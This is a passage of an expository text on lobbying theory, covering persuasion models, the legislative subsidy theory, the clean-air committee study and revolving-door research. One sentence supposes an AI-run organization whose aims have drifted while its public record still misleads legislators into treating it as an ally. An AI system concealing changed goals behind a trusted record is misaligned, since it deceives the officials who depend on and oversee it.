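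A regulator who considers both mistakes equally bad would therefore gain by committing to a stricter standard than her own. The commitment would have to be firm, since the lobby could otherwise produce a study that reached 0.5 and count on her to give way. A standard of evidence fixed in law might hold better than an individual's resolve.

The model assumes that lobbies can design a study as precisely as they like and can't bury a bad result. Real researchers don't have that much precision, and real lobbies can sometimes bury bad results. The exact tie at 70 percent depends on these assumptions, but the basic problem doesn't depend on exact numbers, because whoever chooses the question has some control over how often the answer suits them.

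### How advice can make a whole committee worse off

A single official who reasons correctly, like the regulator, can always ignore advice, so on average listening to it can't make her decisions worse by her own standards. This isn't guaranteed for committees and legislatures.

An example in *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows why. A proposal would benefit one of three voters and hurt the other two. Suppose that a bill would build a research centre in one of three members' districts, each equally likely to be chosen. The member whose district gets the centre gains 1.1, and the other two lose 1 each because their districts help to pay for it. If the members don't know which district will be chosen, each expects to lose 0.3 on average, so all three vote no. If they do know, the two losers vote no. The bill fails in both cases, as it should, since it costs more than it is worth.

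Suppose an agency wants the centre and arranges a site survey that only rules out one of the districts that won't get it. If the survey rules out the third district, the members for the other two each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1. That is worth 0.05 on average, so they vote yes and the bill passes by two votes to one. The same happens with a different pair if the survey rules out a different district, so the bill always passes. Each member loses 0.3 on average and would have been better off without the survey, even though it was accurate and they all understood it.

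The agency could do the same harm without a survey, using only cheap talk. If its head already knew where the centre would go, she could tell the committee one district that wouldn't get it. Members couldn't check this, but she would have no reason to lie, because ruling out any district would get the bill passed.

Schnakenberg (2015), in *Expert advice to a voting body*, proved more generally that an expert with private information about a proposal can lower every voter's average welfare by talking to voters before they decide. Schnakenberg traced the danger to preference cycles, in which one majority prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X. Every voting rule that allows such cycles also allows this harmful persuasion.

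In the research centre example, all the members would agree beforehand to ignore the expert, but once the agency has ruled out the third district, the other two members gain by breaking the agreement. Schnakenberg had already concluded in a dissertation, *Communication in Collective Choice Environments* (2014), that members of a decision-making body are often better off gathering no information than relying on an expert who manipulates them like this.

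Schnakenberg (2017), in *Informational Lobbying and Legislative Voting*, applied the idea to lobbying. In this model, interest groups design different messages for different winning coalitions, and legislators are worse off on average. If reaching legislators takes resources, groups prefer to work through their allies, giving them information to persuade less sympathetic colleagues. The model can therefore explain why lobbyists visit allies even when no rival is trying to win those allies over, whereas the theory of counteractive lobbying requires such a rival. Records of who met whom could also understate how persuasive lobbying is, because the persuasion takes place later, between legislators.

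These results show what can happen, but not how often it does. The research centre example works only if the winning district gains between 1 and 2. Below 1, no pair of members would take the gamble, and above 2, the bill would benefit the members on average. Bills that help a few districts at everyone's expense are common enough in legislatures for the danger to be real. It is harder to say how often a lobby knows enough to choose the right message.

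Alonso and Câmara showed that a majority can end up worse off under simple majority rule even if all the members would agree about the proposal once they knew the truth. The members only need to weigh various risks differently, which lets the politician find evidence that satisfies one majority in some cases and another majority in others.

### Committees with knowledge of their own

Advice can also do harm when committee members follow it instead of their own evidence. Suppose seven members each have their own evidence about a yes-or-no question and are right 65 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent and they all vote on their own evidence, the majority will be right 80 percent of the time. Now suppose an honest expert who is right 70 percent of the time gives everyone the same advice. The expert is better informed than any single member, so each member may be tempted to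 follow the advice. If they all do, the committee will be right only 70 percent of the time.

*Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which committee members who all wanted the same outcome heard from an unbiased expert who was more accurate than any of them. It concludes that expert opinions can help or harm collective decisions. *Using Cheap Talk to Polarize or Unify a Group of Decision Makers* (Jeong, 2018) analyzes a theoretical model with a biased expert and finds that members may ignore their private information and vote as the expert wants, even though they know about the bias.

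Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, reached an even stronger conclusion about large elections. Without outside persuasion, the voters in their model collectively choose as if fully informed. A persuader who knows little about the voters' views can bring about any result by adding information. However, they proved only that each result could occur, so voters might still behave in a way that defeats the persuader. A small committee whose members can talk to one another also has defences that a mass of voters lacks.

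Alonso and Câmara found that if a committee requires a larger majority, it may reject good proposals, but the person seeking approval has to provide better evidence. Every member prefers a unanimity rule when they all agree on which circumstances favour a proposal and would make the same decision if they knew the truth. Unanimity would also have protected the committee in the research centre example, because the district that the agency had ruled out would have used its veto.

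*The downsides of information transmission and voting* (Schnakenberg 2017) compares three other remedies, which are allowing the expert only to endorse or oppose a proposal, encouraging competition between experts, and making the committee consider one dimension of a proposal at a time. None of them prevents all harmful persuasion, but limiting the expert to an endorsement avoids the worst of it while still letting useful information through. In the research centre example, the agency would endorse the bill every time, so the committee would learn nothing and all three members would vote no. However, this rule also denies members the detail they would need to improve a bill.

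In most of these models, the committee can't do its own research, but in Akkar's *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025) it can. A lobbyist who always wants a policy enacted publishes a study, and each member can then spend resources to investigate privately before the committee votes. All the members want to enact good policies and block bad ones, but some need to be more certain than others before approving one. Akkar compared every possible voting rule and found that the best is to let the most demanding member decide alone. No other rule is more likely to enact a good policy, is less likely to enact a bad one, or uses fewer of the members' resources on research.

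The reasoning builds on the example of the strict regulator. Suppose three members do no research of their own and will approve a product if the probability that it is safe is at least 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75 respectively. Under majority rule, the lobby has to satisfy the member who requires 0.6, and can do so with a study that passes 20 unsafe products along with the 30 safe ones. If the member who requires 0.75 decides alone, the study can pass only 10 unsafe products. All the safe products still pass, because the lobby gains nothing by failing them. Allowing members to do research changes this less than one might expect, because the lobby provides enough evidence that the demanding member doesn't need to investigate.

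Akkar's rule would be a poor guide for a legislature. It depends on the lobby reporting its results honestly and on members wanting the same thing and differing only in caution, whereas the members in the research centre example want different things. But it suggests that the most sceptical member may be the best protection for a committee whose job is mainly technical, such as judging product safety.

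### What protects the listener

Checkable claims, rival sources, known motives and penalties for lying all help an official who receives advice, whether it comes from a trade association or an AI-run organization. Each of these conditions prevents only some ways of misleading people.

When officials can check a lobbyist's claims, they can also learn from what the lobbyist leaves out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from models in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie, which go back to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. Suppose that officials can verify any test result a manufacturer publishes. The manufacturer with the best result will publish it. Officials will then think less of those that stay silent, so the one with the next-best result will publish too, and so on until only the one with the worst result gains nothing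 by publishing. This works only if officials know that the results exist, and it doesn't protect them from a study designed to miss faults.

An official is therefore safer if she has some control over which questions a study addresses. Drug regulators have some of this control. Dahm and Porteiro (2005) note in *Informational Lobbying under the Shadow of Political Pressure* that the US Food and Drug Administration requires specific information from drug companies through an elaborate process of clinical trials. A legislator who receives an unsolicited study has no such control. Dahm and Porteiro add that being able to apply political pressure may discourage a lobby from providing any information. Formal requirements may therefore matter most for the lobbies with the most other ways to get what they want.

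Checking also takes effort that officials would rather avoid. Rasmusen (1993), in *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information*, modelled politicians who weigh the cost of investigating against the benefit of re-election, and who would like to rely on lobbyists' information without verifying it. A 1997 comment with the same title argued that Rasmusen had overlooked a plausible outcome, and that lobbying doesn't always fully replace independent investigation. A lobbyist who knows that officials never check has little reason to be accurate. The threat of an occasional check can keep lobbyists honest, but only if officials retain the staff and skill to carry it out.

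A rival can do some of the checking for them. In the research centre example, an opponent of the bill could name the chosen site if they knew it, and the two losing members would then vote no. The benefit can extend beyond what the rival reveals. *When two experts are better than one*, which models shareholders voting with the help of advisers, concludes that one expert's advice can make votes less well informed, while a second independent expert makes them better informed. When the second expert challenges the first, voters start making their own inquiries. However, those experts are unbiased, unlike rival lobbies. Rivals also need money and knowledge, and the people a technical amendment would hurt often lack both.

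An official who knows a lobbyist's motives can discount what the lobbyist says. Suppose the committee in the phase-in example got its advice from a think tank that it believed was neutral but that the manufacturer secretly controlled. It would take the think tank's exact figure at face value, and the phase-in would be a year too long every time. Disclosing who pays for advice prevents this mistake, but it doesn't supply the evidence that a biased source chose not to collect. The regulator who approved 60 products out of 100 already knew exactly what the lobby wanted, and so did the members in Jeong's model.

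Penalties for lying can make a lobby's claims credible, as costly signalling does, but at less expense to honest lobbies. In the earlier example, a bill was worth 40 to a lobby if it was bad for the public. If officials catch one lie in five, and a lobby they catch loses 250 in fines, contracts or future access, the expected penalty for lying is 50. That is more than the 40 the lobby could gain, so it will not call a bad bill good. A lobby with a good bill tells the truth and spends nothing, whereas in the signalling example it had to spend 60. The loss of access is probably the more important penalty in Washington, but, like the unwritten bargains between donors and politicians, it works only if future dealings are worth more to the lobby than a single win. No penalty for lying would apply to the agency that wanted the research centre, since everything it told the committee was true.

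## Lobbying as help for allied legislators: the subsidy theory since 2006

Hall and Deardorff designed the subsidy theory to explain two patterns that fit the older theories badly. Lobbyists concentrate on firm allies, and groups with little money or electoral support to offer still get plenty of access. Both patterns make sense if lobbyists mainly supply help, because only allies will use it and a think tank can offer it as well as a corporation can.

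### A legislator's limited hours

The theory rests on five assumptions. First, legislators have to work to influence policy, since drafting amendments, negotiating and winning over colleagues all take effort, and only voting takes almost no effort. Second, they have too little time, staff and information to do everything they want. Third, each legislator cares about several issues. Fourth, each cares about some issues more than others. Fifth, lobbyists specialize in a few issues, so they know more about those issues and have more time for them than most legislators do.

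The assumption of scarcity is plausible. Ellis and Groll (2018), in *Strategic Legislative Subsidies*, report that in 2009 the average House member had 16 staff and the average senator 43, to cover every subject Congress deals with.

Lobbyists can supply policy analysis, political intelligence (such as a count of how colleagues plan to vote) and plain labour. One senator told the political scientist Donald Matthews, whose book came out in 1960, that lobbyists could explain in half an hour what would take hours to learn by reading. Ellis and Groll mention later examples. Citigroup's lobbyists supplied 70 of the 85 lines of a bill in the House Financial Services Committee, with only two words changed, for grammar. Lobbyists for the biotechnology company Genentech gave talking points to 42 House members, split evenly between the parties, who put them into the Congressional Record with few or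 no changes.

In Hall and Deardorff's model, a legislator divides a fixed amount of effort between the lobbyist's issue and everything else to get the mix of progress she values most. Progress can mean improving a bill, making it more likely to pass, or delaying a bad one. Lobbying increases the effort she has available without changing her priorities.

### Gifts and matching grants

Suppose two legislators each have 100 staff-hours a month. The first spends 20 percent of that time on product safety and the second spends 60 percent. A lobbyist gives each 20 free hours of work on product safety, perhaps by writing a speech the legislator had already decided to give.

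Each legislator now has 120 hours and divides them in the same proportions as before, because their priorities haven't changed. Work on product safety rises from 20 hours to 24 for the first legislator and from 60 to 72 for the second. The lobbyist spends all the free hours on product safety, but the first legislator moves 16 of her own hours to other issues, while the second moves only 8. The same gift therefore adds three times as much work on product safety for the second legislator, 12 hours rather than 4.

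Once the gift passes 25 hours, the first legislator has none of her own hours left to move away from product safety, so every further free hour adds a full hour of work on it. Gifts that large become more plausible if AI makes drafting very cheap.

Hall and Deardorff think that most lobbying requires effort from the legislator too. A lobbyist can write an amendment, but only a member can offer it, and the member's staff have to understand it well enough to defend it. They therefore compare lobbying to a matching grant, which grows with what the recipient puts in.

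Suppose the lobbyist supplies one free hour for every hour that the legislator's own staff spend on product safety. Each staff-hour now produces two hours of work, so progress on product safety costs the legislator half as much as before. If an hour of work is equally productive on any issue, the model gives this rule:

A / O = w^(σ − 1) × (1 + m)^σ

A is total work on product safety, including the free hours, and O is work on everything else. The weight w is how much the legislator cares about product safety, and m is the number of free hours she gets for each hour of her own. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily she shifts from one issue to another when the other starts to take less of her own time.

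With an elasticity of 2, a one-for-one match multiplies the ratio of A to O by 2², or 4. The first legislator started with 20 hours on product safety and 80 on everything else, a ratio of 1 to 4, so the match makes the two equal. If she spends x of her own hours on product safety, total work on it is 2x and work on everything else is 100 − x, so x is about 33.

| | Own hours on product safety | Free hours | Total on product safety | Hours on everything else |
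|---|---|---|---|---|
| First legislator, no help | 20 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| First legislator, gift of 20 hours | 4 | 20 | 24 | 96 |
| First legislator, one-for-one match | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| Second legislator, no help | 60 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Second legislator, gift of 20 hours | 52 | 20 | 72 | 48 |
| Second legislator, one-for-one match | 75 | 75 | 150 | 25 |

The gift left both legislators with more time for other issues, while the match took time away from those issues. The match's effect depends on the elasticity. If it were 1, the first legislator would still spend 20 of her own hours on product safety, the match would double the total to 40, and she would still have 80 for everything else. If it were below 1, she would use part of the help to free up time for other issues, as she did with the gift. Hall and Deardorff suppose that only a lobbyist who works with a legislator regularly could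 estimate her elasticity.

### What the theory predicts

Several predictions separate the subsidy theory from its rivals:

- Lobbyists concentrate on their strongest allies, seldom approach undecided legislators and leave opponents alone. Theories of vote-buying and persuasion usually make undecided legislators the main target.
- Lobbying makes allies work harder on the issue, even though it doesn't change their position.
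- Groups with no PAC and no large membership can get access, and their help also makes allies more active.
- Among equally committed allies, lobbyists prefer those who can get the most done, such as committee chairs and party leaders.
- Opposing groups lobby different legislators, so neither side's choice of whom to visit depends much on the other's.
- Legislators seek out friendly lobbyists. David Whiteman had found in 1995 that congressional offices often do this.

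The subsidy theory also avoids the enforcement problem in exchange theories. An allied legislator who uses a lobbyist's draft is doing what she already wanted to do, so the theory doesn't depend on either side keeping a promise.

The prediction about the strongest allies is less secure than it looks, because Hall and Deardorff derive it from simple gifts but consider matching more realistic. In the matching example, the lobbyist gives the weaker ally 33 hours and gets 47 more hours of work on product safety, or 1.4 for each hour given. The lobbyist gives the stronger ally 75 hours and gets 90 more, or 1.2 for each. The weaker ally gives a better return because she has more time to divert from other issues. By Hall and Deardorff's formula, this happens whenever the elasticity is above 1 and the two legislators are equally productive. Lobbyists may still prefer strong allies because those allies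 can use more help and are less likely to change sides.

Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to buy or persuade legislators. They expect this when a legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote is likely to decide the matter, and the result is in doubt. They think these conditions rarely hold together, because much of the work on a bill takes place in committee or in private. Even when they do, a lobbyist may work through an ally, giving her the names and concerns of wavering colleagues so she can persuade them.

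Campaign contributions play a modest role in this account. A few hundred dollars may confirm to a legislator that a group shares her aims, or get a lobbyist's phone call returned. The lobbyist can then offer help instead of asking for a favour.

### Fifty-one legislators and a clean air rule

In *What Happens After the Alarm?* (2008), Hall and Kristina Miler tested the theory using a dispute over air pollution. In late 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed stricter limits on smog and soot. Health and environmental groups supported the proposal, and industries such as steel, mining and electricity opposed it. Hall and Miler studied how lobbying affected the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee, which oversaw the EPA's clean air rules.

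They interviewed 15 of the 22 main lobbyists, six for the proposal and nine against, and asked how often each had been in contact with each member's office. To find out where members stood, they used private files in which the health and environmental groups had rated every member more than a month before the lobbying began. They then counted the substantive points each member made for or against the proposal in letters to the EPA and at five hearings.

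Both sides mostly lobbied their allies. The health and environmental groups had more than twice as many contacts with allies as with uncommitted members, and over four times as many as with opponents. Industry's ratios were over three to one and almost six to one. These are total contacts, so they partly reflect how many members were allies, uncommitted or opponents. Even so, industry, which reportedly spent over $40 million on the fight, put strikingly little of its effort into uncommitted members.

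Members who had more contacts with friendly lobbyists made more points for or against the proposal. Hall and Miler took into account members' committee positions, their expected support for the proposal, and pollution and manufacturing jobs in their districts. They estimated that a typical ally of the health and environmental groups would make about one point in favour with no contacts and almost four with 30. A typical industry ally would make about 2.5 points against with no contacts, four with 30, and 12.5 with 80. Industry had at least 30 contacts with each of nine members, while the health and environmental groups had more than 30 with only one. The effect was larger for committee leaders, as the theory predicts. Contacts with uncommitted members and opponents had no clear effect.

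Contributions didn't explain the difference. Industry PACs had given committee members up to $153,000 each in the previous election cycle, and more than half the members had received at least $30,000. Hall and Frank Wayman had argued in 1990 that such money buys an ally's time. But in the clean air dispute, industry allies who received more money were no more active against the proposal once Hall and Miler controlled for lobbying. The money didn't quiet the proposal's supporters either.

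The interviews make the subsidy explanation more convincing. Lobbyists described compiling data, making research understandable and drafting questions for hearings. One said inexperienced staff made "panic calls" just before hearings because their members needed something to ask.

Lobbyists might have called the allies they already expected to be active. Hall and Miler checked for this by predicting lobbying from other facts about each member, and found no sign that it had distorted their results. But those facts included the member's party and earlier news coverage of the member on clean air, which could easily affect how active a member is even without lobbying. The check is also weak evidence because it covered only 51 members and one dispute.

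Lobbyists might instead have persuaded their allies to see the issue as more important, which would also fit the counts. Hall and Deardorff note that this would have almost the same effect as a matching grant. In the earlier example, doubling the weight the first legislator puts on product safety would raise her own hours on it from 20 to 33, exactly as the match did. The interviews are therefore better evidence than the counts that lobbyists were supplying work.

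Industry's lobbying made its allies more active, and it had about twice as many contacts with committee members as the other side, but it still lost the dispute. President Clinton approved the stricter standards in June 1997, and industry eventually lost its challenge in the Supreme Court.

### How the agenda can move without a bribe

In *Republic, Lost*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (2011) accepts much of the subsidy theory but denies that lobbying is therefore harmless. He imagines a new member of Congress who campaigned on stopping Internet piracy and on helping working mothers on welfare. On her first day, lobbyists queue up to help with piracy, and nobody comes about welfare. Two years later, she has supported only causes she believes in, but the help on offer has determined how much she did for each.

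Hall and Deardorff had already raised this problem. They point out that the member faces no ethical test, because she is grateful for help with something she promised to do. Her staff put aside a low-priority item to work with the lobbyist, and nobody knows whom that item would have helped. They write that representation can be compromised "without individual representatives being compromised".

Whether welfare loses depends on how the help works. If the piracy lobbyists' help is a simple gift, the member will use some of the time it saves her to do more about welfare. If it is a matching grant and her elasticity is 2, everything else, including welfare, will get less of her time, as it did when the first legislator's 80 hours fell to 67. Hall and Deardorff say unequal help would violate the principle of equal representation even if welfare gained a little, since piracy would gain much more.

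Lessig adds that legislators may never hear the other side of an issue. When he spoke to members of Congress about copyright, he found that many didn't know anyone could believe in copyright and still disagree with the film and music industries. In October 2009, while Congress was working on financial reform, 1,537 registered lobbyists represented financial institutions, 25 times the number representing consumer groups, unions and other supporters of strong reform.

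Such figures don't show that lobbying set the agenda. An essay on Lessig's book in The New York Review of Books points out that health care companies probably lobby so heavily because Congress spends so much time on health care. Bankers' lobbyists also had good reason to turn up once Congress was rewriting the rules for banks. Lessig's experience with copyright is better evidence of the harm he describes, though it is only one person's.

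Lessig's most serious objection is that some of the legislators Hall and Deardorff treat as a group's existing allies may have adopted its aims because they expected to need its support. Former Representative Vin Weber described members keeping a mental checklist of what they must do to retain their PAC contributors. A member who chooses a position this way never changes her vote, so a study that looks for changed votes will miss the influence. Lessig thinks this happens mostly on obscure issues, where a member has no strong view and few voters are watching.

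The exchange theory would then help explain the agreement between lobbyists and legislators that the subsidy theory takes as given. Lessig supports this claim mainly with politicians' recollections, which show that some members think this way but not how many. Hall and Miler's test can't rule it out, because the ratings they used recorded members' positions before the lobbying, not how members came to hold them.

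Public interest groups can also subsidize legislators, which weakens the objection about the agenda. Lessig's imaginary member would probably find help on welfare, since the think tanks that Hall and Deardorff list include the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which works on programs for poor families. The political scientist Jeffrey Berry found that citizen groups rely on a reputation for accurate research, and that their reports are more likely than companies' reports to get favourable press coverage. In the clean air dispute, 30 contacts from health and environmental groups produced about three extra points from an ally, compared with 1.5 for industry.

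But that dispute also shows the limits of the reply, because industry could afford many more contacts. In their 2001 draft, *Lobbying for the Public Interest*, Hall and Miler said their results showed the impact of public interest groups most clearly. By 2008 they were also stressing industry's advantage, and warned that Congress's oversight priorities could tilt towards groups with money even if its votes didn't. Hall and Deardorff also caution that public interest groups' ability to influence legislators doesn't mean they can balance business.

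### Knowing what a group wants

A legislator who accepts a draft from a lobbyist needs to know that the lobbyist shares her goals. Hall and Deardorff assume that legislators can tell, usually without difficulty, because most groups have stated their positions publicly in testimony, reports, press releases and websites. Deception is also risky, since a reputation for even mild dishonesty can lose a lobbyist access to legislators. A lobbyist who shares the legislator's goals gains nothing by misleading her and has good reason to give her the best advice available.

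These are good reasons for a trade association that has testified on the same subject for years, but weaker ones for a new organization or one whose aims have changed. An AI-run organization whose aims have drifted could still have a long public record of supporting safe products, and legislators who relied on that record would mistake it for an ally.

Even a well-known group can share a legislator's broad aim but differ on the details. Suppose a manufacturer and its ally on the committee both want a five-year phase-in of the new safety tests. The manufacturer's draft might also define "product" so narrowly that half of its range is exempt from testing. The ally knows that the manufacturer wants a phase-in, but this gives her no reason to check the definition, and she accepted the draft because she had no time to write one. Hall and Deardorff acknowledge that dishonesty may return when aims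 differ in this way, but leave the problem to later work.

### Officials who attract the help

In Hall and Deardorff's model, lobbyists choose whom to help, and legislators respond. In Ellis and Groll's model, officials also act to attract help. An official must decide whether to keep a policy or reform it, but she isn't sure which is right for the public. She has enough resources to study the question or to carry out a reform, but not both. The lobby wants the reform either way, so if she studies the question and finds in favour of reform, the lobby will supply the resources she lacks to carry it out.

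Suppose she has 100 hours. A study takes 40 hours and gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, a reform takes 80 hours, and making the right decision is worth 200 hours to her. She initially thinks reform is 85 percent likely to be right. If she reforms without a study, the decision is worth 170 hours to her on average, and subtracting the 80 hours the reform takes leaves 90.

An official with enough hours for both would do the same. A study would raise the average value of her decision to 180, but doing it would take 40 off that. Its findings would support reform 78 percent of the time, so carrying out the reform would take off another 62 on average, leaving her with only 78.

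The official with 100 hours does better by studying, because she knows the lobby will contribute 20 hours if the study favours reform. This lowers the average time she needs to carry out the reform to 47 hours and leaves her with 93. She investigates more than a better-resourced official would because the lobby will do part of the work.

The lobby would have preferred her not to investigate. It would then have been certain to get the reform without contributing any hours. Now it gets the reform 78 percent of the time and has to contribute 20 hours whenever it does. Ellis and Groll show that a lobby in this position may deliberately use up its own resources on a study that reveals little. It then can't help her later, so she has no reason to do a study that would leave her too few hours for the reform.

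The prospect of help can also benefit the lobby. If the official initially thinks reform is only 45 percent likely to be right and has plenty of hours of her own, she keeps the existing policy without doing a study. If she instead has 100 hours and the prospect of help, she does the study, and it supports reform 46 percent of the time.

This is somewhat like an exchange, since the official does the study partly because it may bring her resources, but she doesn't offer the lobby any particular answer. She had leaned against reform, and an outsider would see her change her position while receiving help from a lobby that wanted it. Ellis and Groll warn that financial records of such a case could look like evidence of bribery, even though the study changed her mind. A researcher who recorded her position only when the help arrived would wrongly count her as an ally from the start.

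## Tests of expertise, connections and vote-buying, 2012 to 2020

A record of an official taking help from a lobby usually fits more than one theory, so in the 2010s economists and political scientists looked for situations where the theories predict different results.

Only the exchange theory predicts that officials will ignore a group that offers them nothing, or that contributions will cluster around close votes. Only the persuasion theory predicts that a statement with no money or labour behind it can change an official's mind, or that officials will listen to knowledgeable opponents. Only the subsidy theory predicts that lobbying will make allies work harder without changing anyone's position, as Hall and Miler had found in the clean air dispute.

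Much of the new research examined whether clients pay lobbyists for their expertise or their connections. The answer doesn't by itself settle whether lobbying supplies information or buys influence, because a lobbyist who knows a senator well could use the relationship to ask for a favour or to get a true statement believed.

### When the senator leaves

Lobbyists tend to say they earn their fees through knowledge. In a survey that Robert Salisbury and colleagues published in 1989, lobbyists rated knowledge of policy and of how government works above personal connections. Earnings alone can't show whether they are right, because a former Senate aide, for example, has both knowledge and connections.

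Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, separated the effects of expertise and connections by tracking the lobbying revenue of former Senate aides before and after the senator they had worked for left office. When a senator retires, a former aide still understands health policy and Senate procedure but no longer has that connection in the Senate. Revenue fell by 24 percent. The drop was immediate and long-lasting, and it was larger if the senator was more senior or sat on more powerful committees. In *The Power of K Street* (2011), an article about an earlier version of the research, the three economists put the loss at $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. They also found that former aides were more likely to quit lobbying after the senator left.

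The aides' revenue dropped abruptly when the politician left. If the fall had nothing to do with connections, and less able aides had simply worked for less able politicians whose careers were already in decline, revenue should have been slipping for some time. The economists' working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), also reports a sharp drop for the aides of a small group of senators who left unexpectedly.

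This is strong evidence that clients pay for the relationship, because the relationship ends while the lobbyist's ability stays the same. It is much weaker evidence about what clients get from the relationship, because a former aide also knows what the senator cares about and which arguments the senator finds convincing, and that knowledge loses its value on the same day. The 76 percent of revenue that remained does not measure the value of expertise either, since former aides usually know other people in Congress.

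### Following a politician to a new subject

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, studied the whole federal lobbying industry, about 37,000 lobbyists, from 1999 to 2008. Lobbying reports don't name the politicians lobbyists meet, so the economists counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had personally donated to the politician's campaign. The median donation was $500.

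Using contributions to identify lobbyists' ties to politicians misses many real ones. Of 127 lobbyists who had relatives in Congress, only 39 percent had given to those relatives. The measure is also awkward for testing the exchange theory, which treats a contribution as a payment. Bertrand and colleagues defend it by showing that lobbyists didn't systematically give more to politicians who held important committee posts. Former aides' contributions to their old employers didn't cluster around close elections either. They conclude that most of these contributions reflect existing relationships.

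They then looked at what happened when a politician changed committees, for example from health to defence. A lobbyist hired for knowledge of health policy should keep working on health, while one hired for knowing that politician should start working on defence. Many lobbyists followed the politician. A lobbyist and a politician took up between 17 and 77 percent more new subjects together if they were already connected. The lower figures come from stricter comparisons that allow for differences between individual lobbyists. Lobbyists followed only politicians of their own party.

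Bertrand and colleagues also found signs that politicians value expertise. In theory, an official can learn more from two advisers with opposite biases than from one, because each makes it harder for the other to exaggerate. Politicians who want information should therefore be more willing to deal with lobbyists from the other party if those lobbyists are experts. The economists classed lobbyists as specialists if a single subject made up at least a quarter of their work, by value, in every year they were active. Among lobbyists connected to a politician, about 26 percent of specialists belonged to the other party, compared with 17 percent of nonspecialists. The gap was about 15 points for Democratic politicians and 5 for Republicans.

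A pure exchange of favours may also explain this gap, although they argue that it gives no obvious reason for it. A lobbyist who works only on farm policy has to deal with the agriculture committees, whose members come from both parties, while a generalist can choose subjects on which friends already have power. The specialist might therefore give to both parties even if the gifts bought favours. A gift from a lobbyist also doesn't prove that the politician listened. Specialists from the other party made up only 7.6 percent of the average politician's connected lobbyists, while nonspecialists from the politician's own party made up 59 percent.

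Connections and expertise differed most clearly in price. Bertrand and colleagues compared lobbying reports that covered the same subjects and listed the same number of lobbyists. Clients paid 8 to 10 percent more if the team included someone connected to a relevant politician, and 3 to 5 percent more if it included a relevant specialist. On an average report of $63,200, that meant about $5,000 to $6,300 more for a connection and about $1,900 to $3,200 more for a specialist. When the economists compared individual lobbyists instead of teams, specialists earned no premium.

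Revenue also followed political power. In the first year of President George W. Bush's second term, when Republicans held the White House and Congress, Republican lobbyists brought in up to 30 percent more than Democratic ones. Specialists, by contrast, didn't bring in more when their subject became busy, because nonspecialists took the extra work.

Prices reflect scarcity as well as usefulness. A company can send one of its own engineers to a meeting or hire a professor for a week, but it can't quickly produce someone whom a committee chair has known for ten years. Connections could therefore cost more than expertise even if the information presented at the meeting influences the legislator more. Bertrand and colleagues make this point themselves, noting that experts can come from industry or universities and need not be lobbyists. Their measure of expertise is also crude, since a lobbyist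 with only one client may count as a specialist without knowing much about the subject.

### Friends among the staff

Members of Congress leave much of the work on bills to their staff, so a lobbyist's most useful contacts may be former colleagues rather than a former boss. Joshua McCrain tested this in a 2018 article that became part of his dissertation, *Labor Markets, Policymaking, and Representation in Congress* (McCrain 2020). He matched congressional employment records to lobbying reports and found 2,524 former staff members who had joined lobbying firms. For each one, he counted how many people from their old offices still worked in Congress during the new lobbyist's first year.

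Lobbyists had an average of 70 staff contacts. Those with 58 more than average, or one standard deviation, brought in about $118,000 more in their first year than otherwise similar lobbyists. McCrain also found that a tie to a serving senator no longer had a statistically significant effect once he accounted for the lobbyist's staff contacts and former rank. That result is fragile, because the tie was significant again when he counted the offices in which a lobbyist had a contact instead of the contacts themselves.

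Able people may make more friends and win more clients, which would make friendships look more valuable than they are. McCrain controlled for job titles, years in Congress, education and how fast each person's pay had risen, and the result held. In a stricter test, he followed the same lobbyists over several years as their old colleagues left Congress. The estimated effect was similar in size but not statistically significant (p = 0.11), so his evidence is weaker than that from departing senators.

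Egerod and McCrain later studied the reverse case, in which a lobbyist leaves a firm for a government job. The firm loses that person's expertise but gains a friend in government. Its revenue rose by 36 percent, or about $320,000 a year, partly because firms sell the new connection to existing clients as a premium service. If clients were mainly paying for its lobbyists' expertise, the firm's revenue should have fallen.

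McCrain thinks staff contacts are valuable because they make it easier for a lobbyist to help a congressional office, as the subsidy theory suggests. Staff draft bills and prepare for hearings, so a lobbyist who wants to supply labour needs to know them. But staff also influence whom the member sees and what the member reads, so a lobbyist who wanted to trade favours would need to know them too.

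### Favours or trust

Clients clearly pay for connections, but connections could work in more than one way. On a cynical reading, a friend in Congress does what the lobbyist asks, out of loyalty or in the hope of something in return. The main alternative is that officials can't check most of what they hear, so they rely on people they know. John Boehner, a Republican congressman who later became Speaker of the House, said in 2006 that many lobbyists who visited members' offices were "complete mysteries to us". He argued that only long-standing personal relationships let members tell honest lobbyists from the rest.

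Bertrand and colleagues favour a version of this second explanation. They doubt that clients would pay such large fees to someone who only carries messages, and suggest that a connected lobbyist adds credibility or political judgement to the client's information. They point to models by Thomas Groll and Christopher Ellis in which lobbyists check what their clients tell them and build a reputation with politicians.

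The explanation fits well with the persuasion theory's point about penalties for lying. A former aide whose tie to a senator brings in $177,000 a year has a strong reason not to mislead that senator. When the senator retires, the lobbyist's reputation with that office becomes worthless and revenue falls, as it would also if the lobbyist had been selling favours.

The prospect of future dealings keeps a lobbyist honest, but it also helps to sustain secret bargains, as it did in the experiment by Großer and colleagues. A ten-year relationship between a lobbyist and a senator could therefore support honest advice, an unspoken exchange of favours, or both.

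Blanes i Vidal and colleagues say that lobbyists' larger losses after powerful senators left are consistent with lobbyists selling access to those senators. That is probably true, but a believable message is also worth more if it reaches the chair of an important committee, so the pattern doesn't show what the lobbyists did with the access.

Clients may be paying lobbyists partly for information from Congress. As McCrain recounts, Timothy LaPira and Herschel Thomas argue that former officials mainly help clients protect themselves against political uncertainty. A company that learns early that a committee has dropped a bill can cancel an expensive plan to comply with it. The company would pay well for that news even if its lobbyist never changed an official's mind or asked for a favour.

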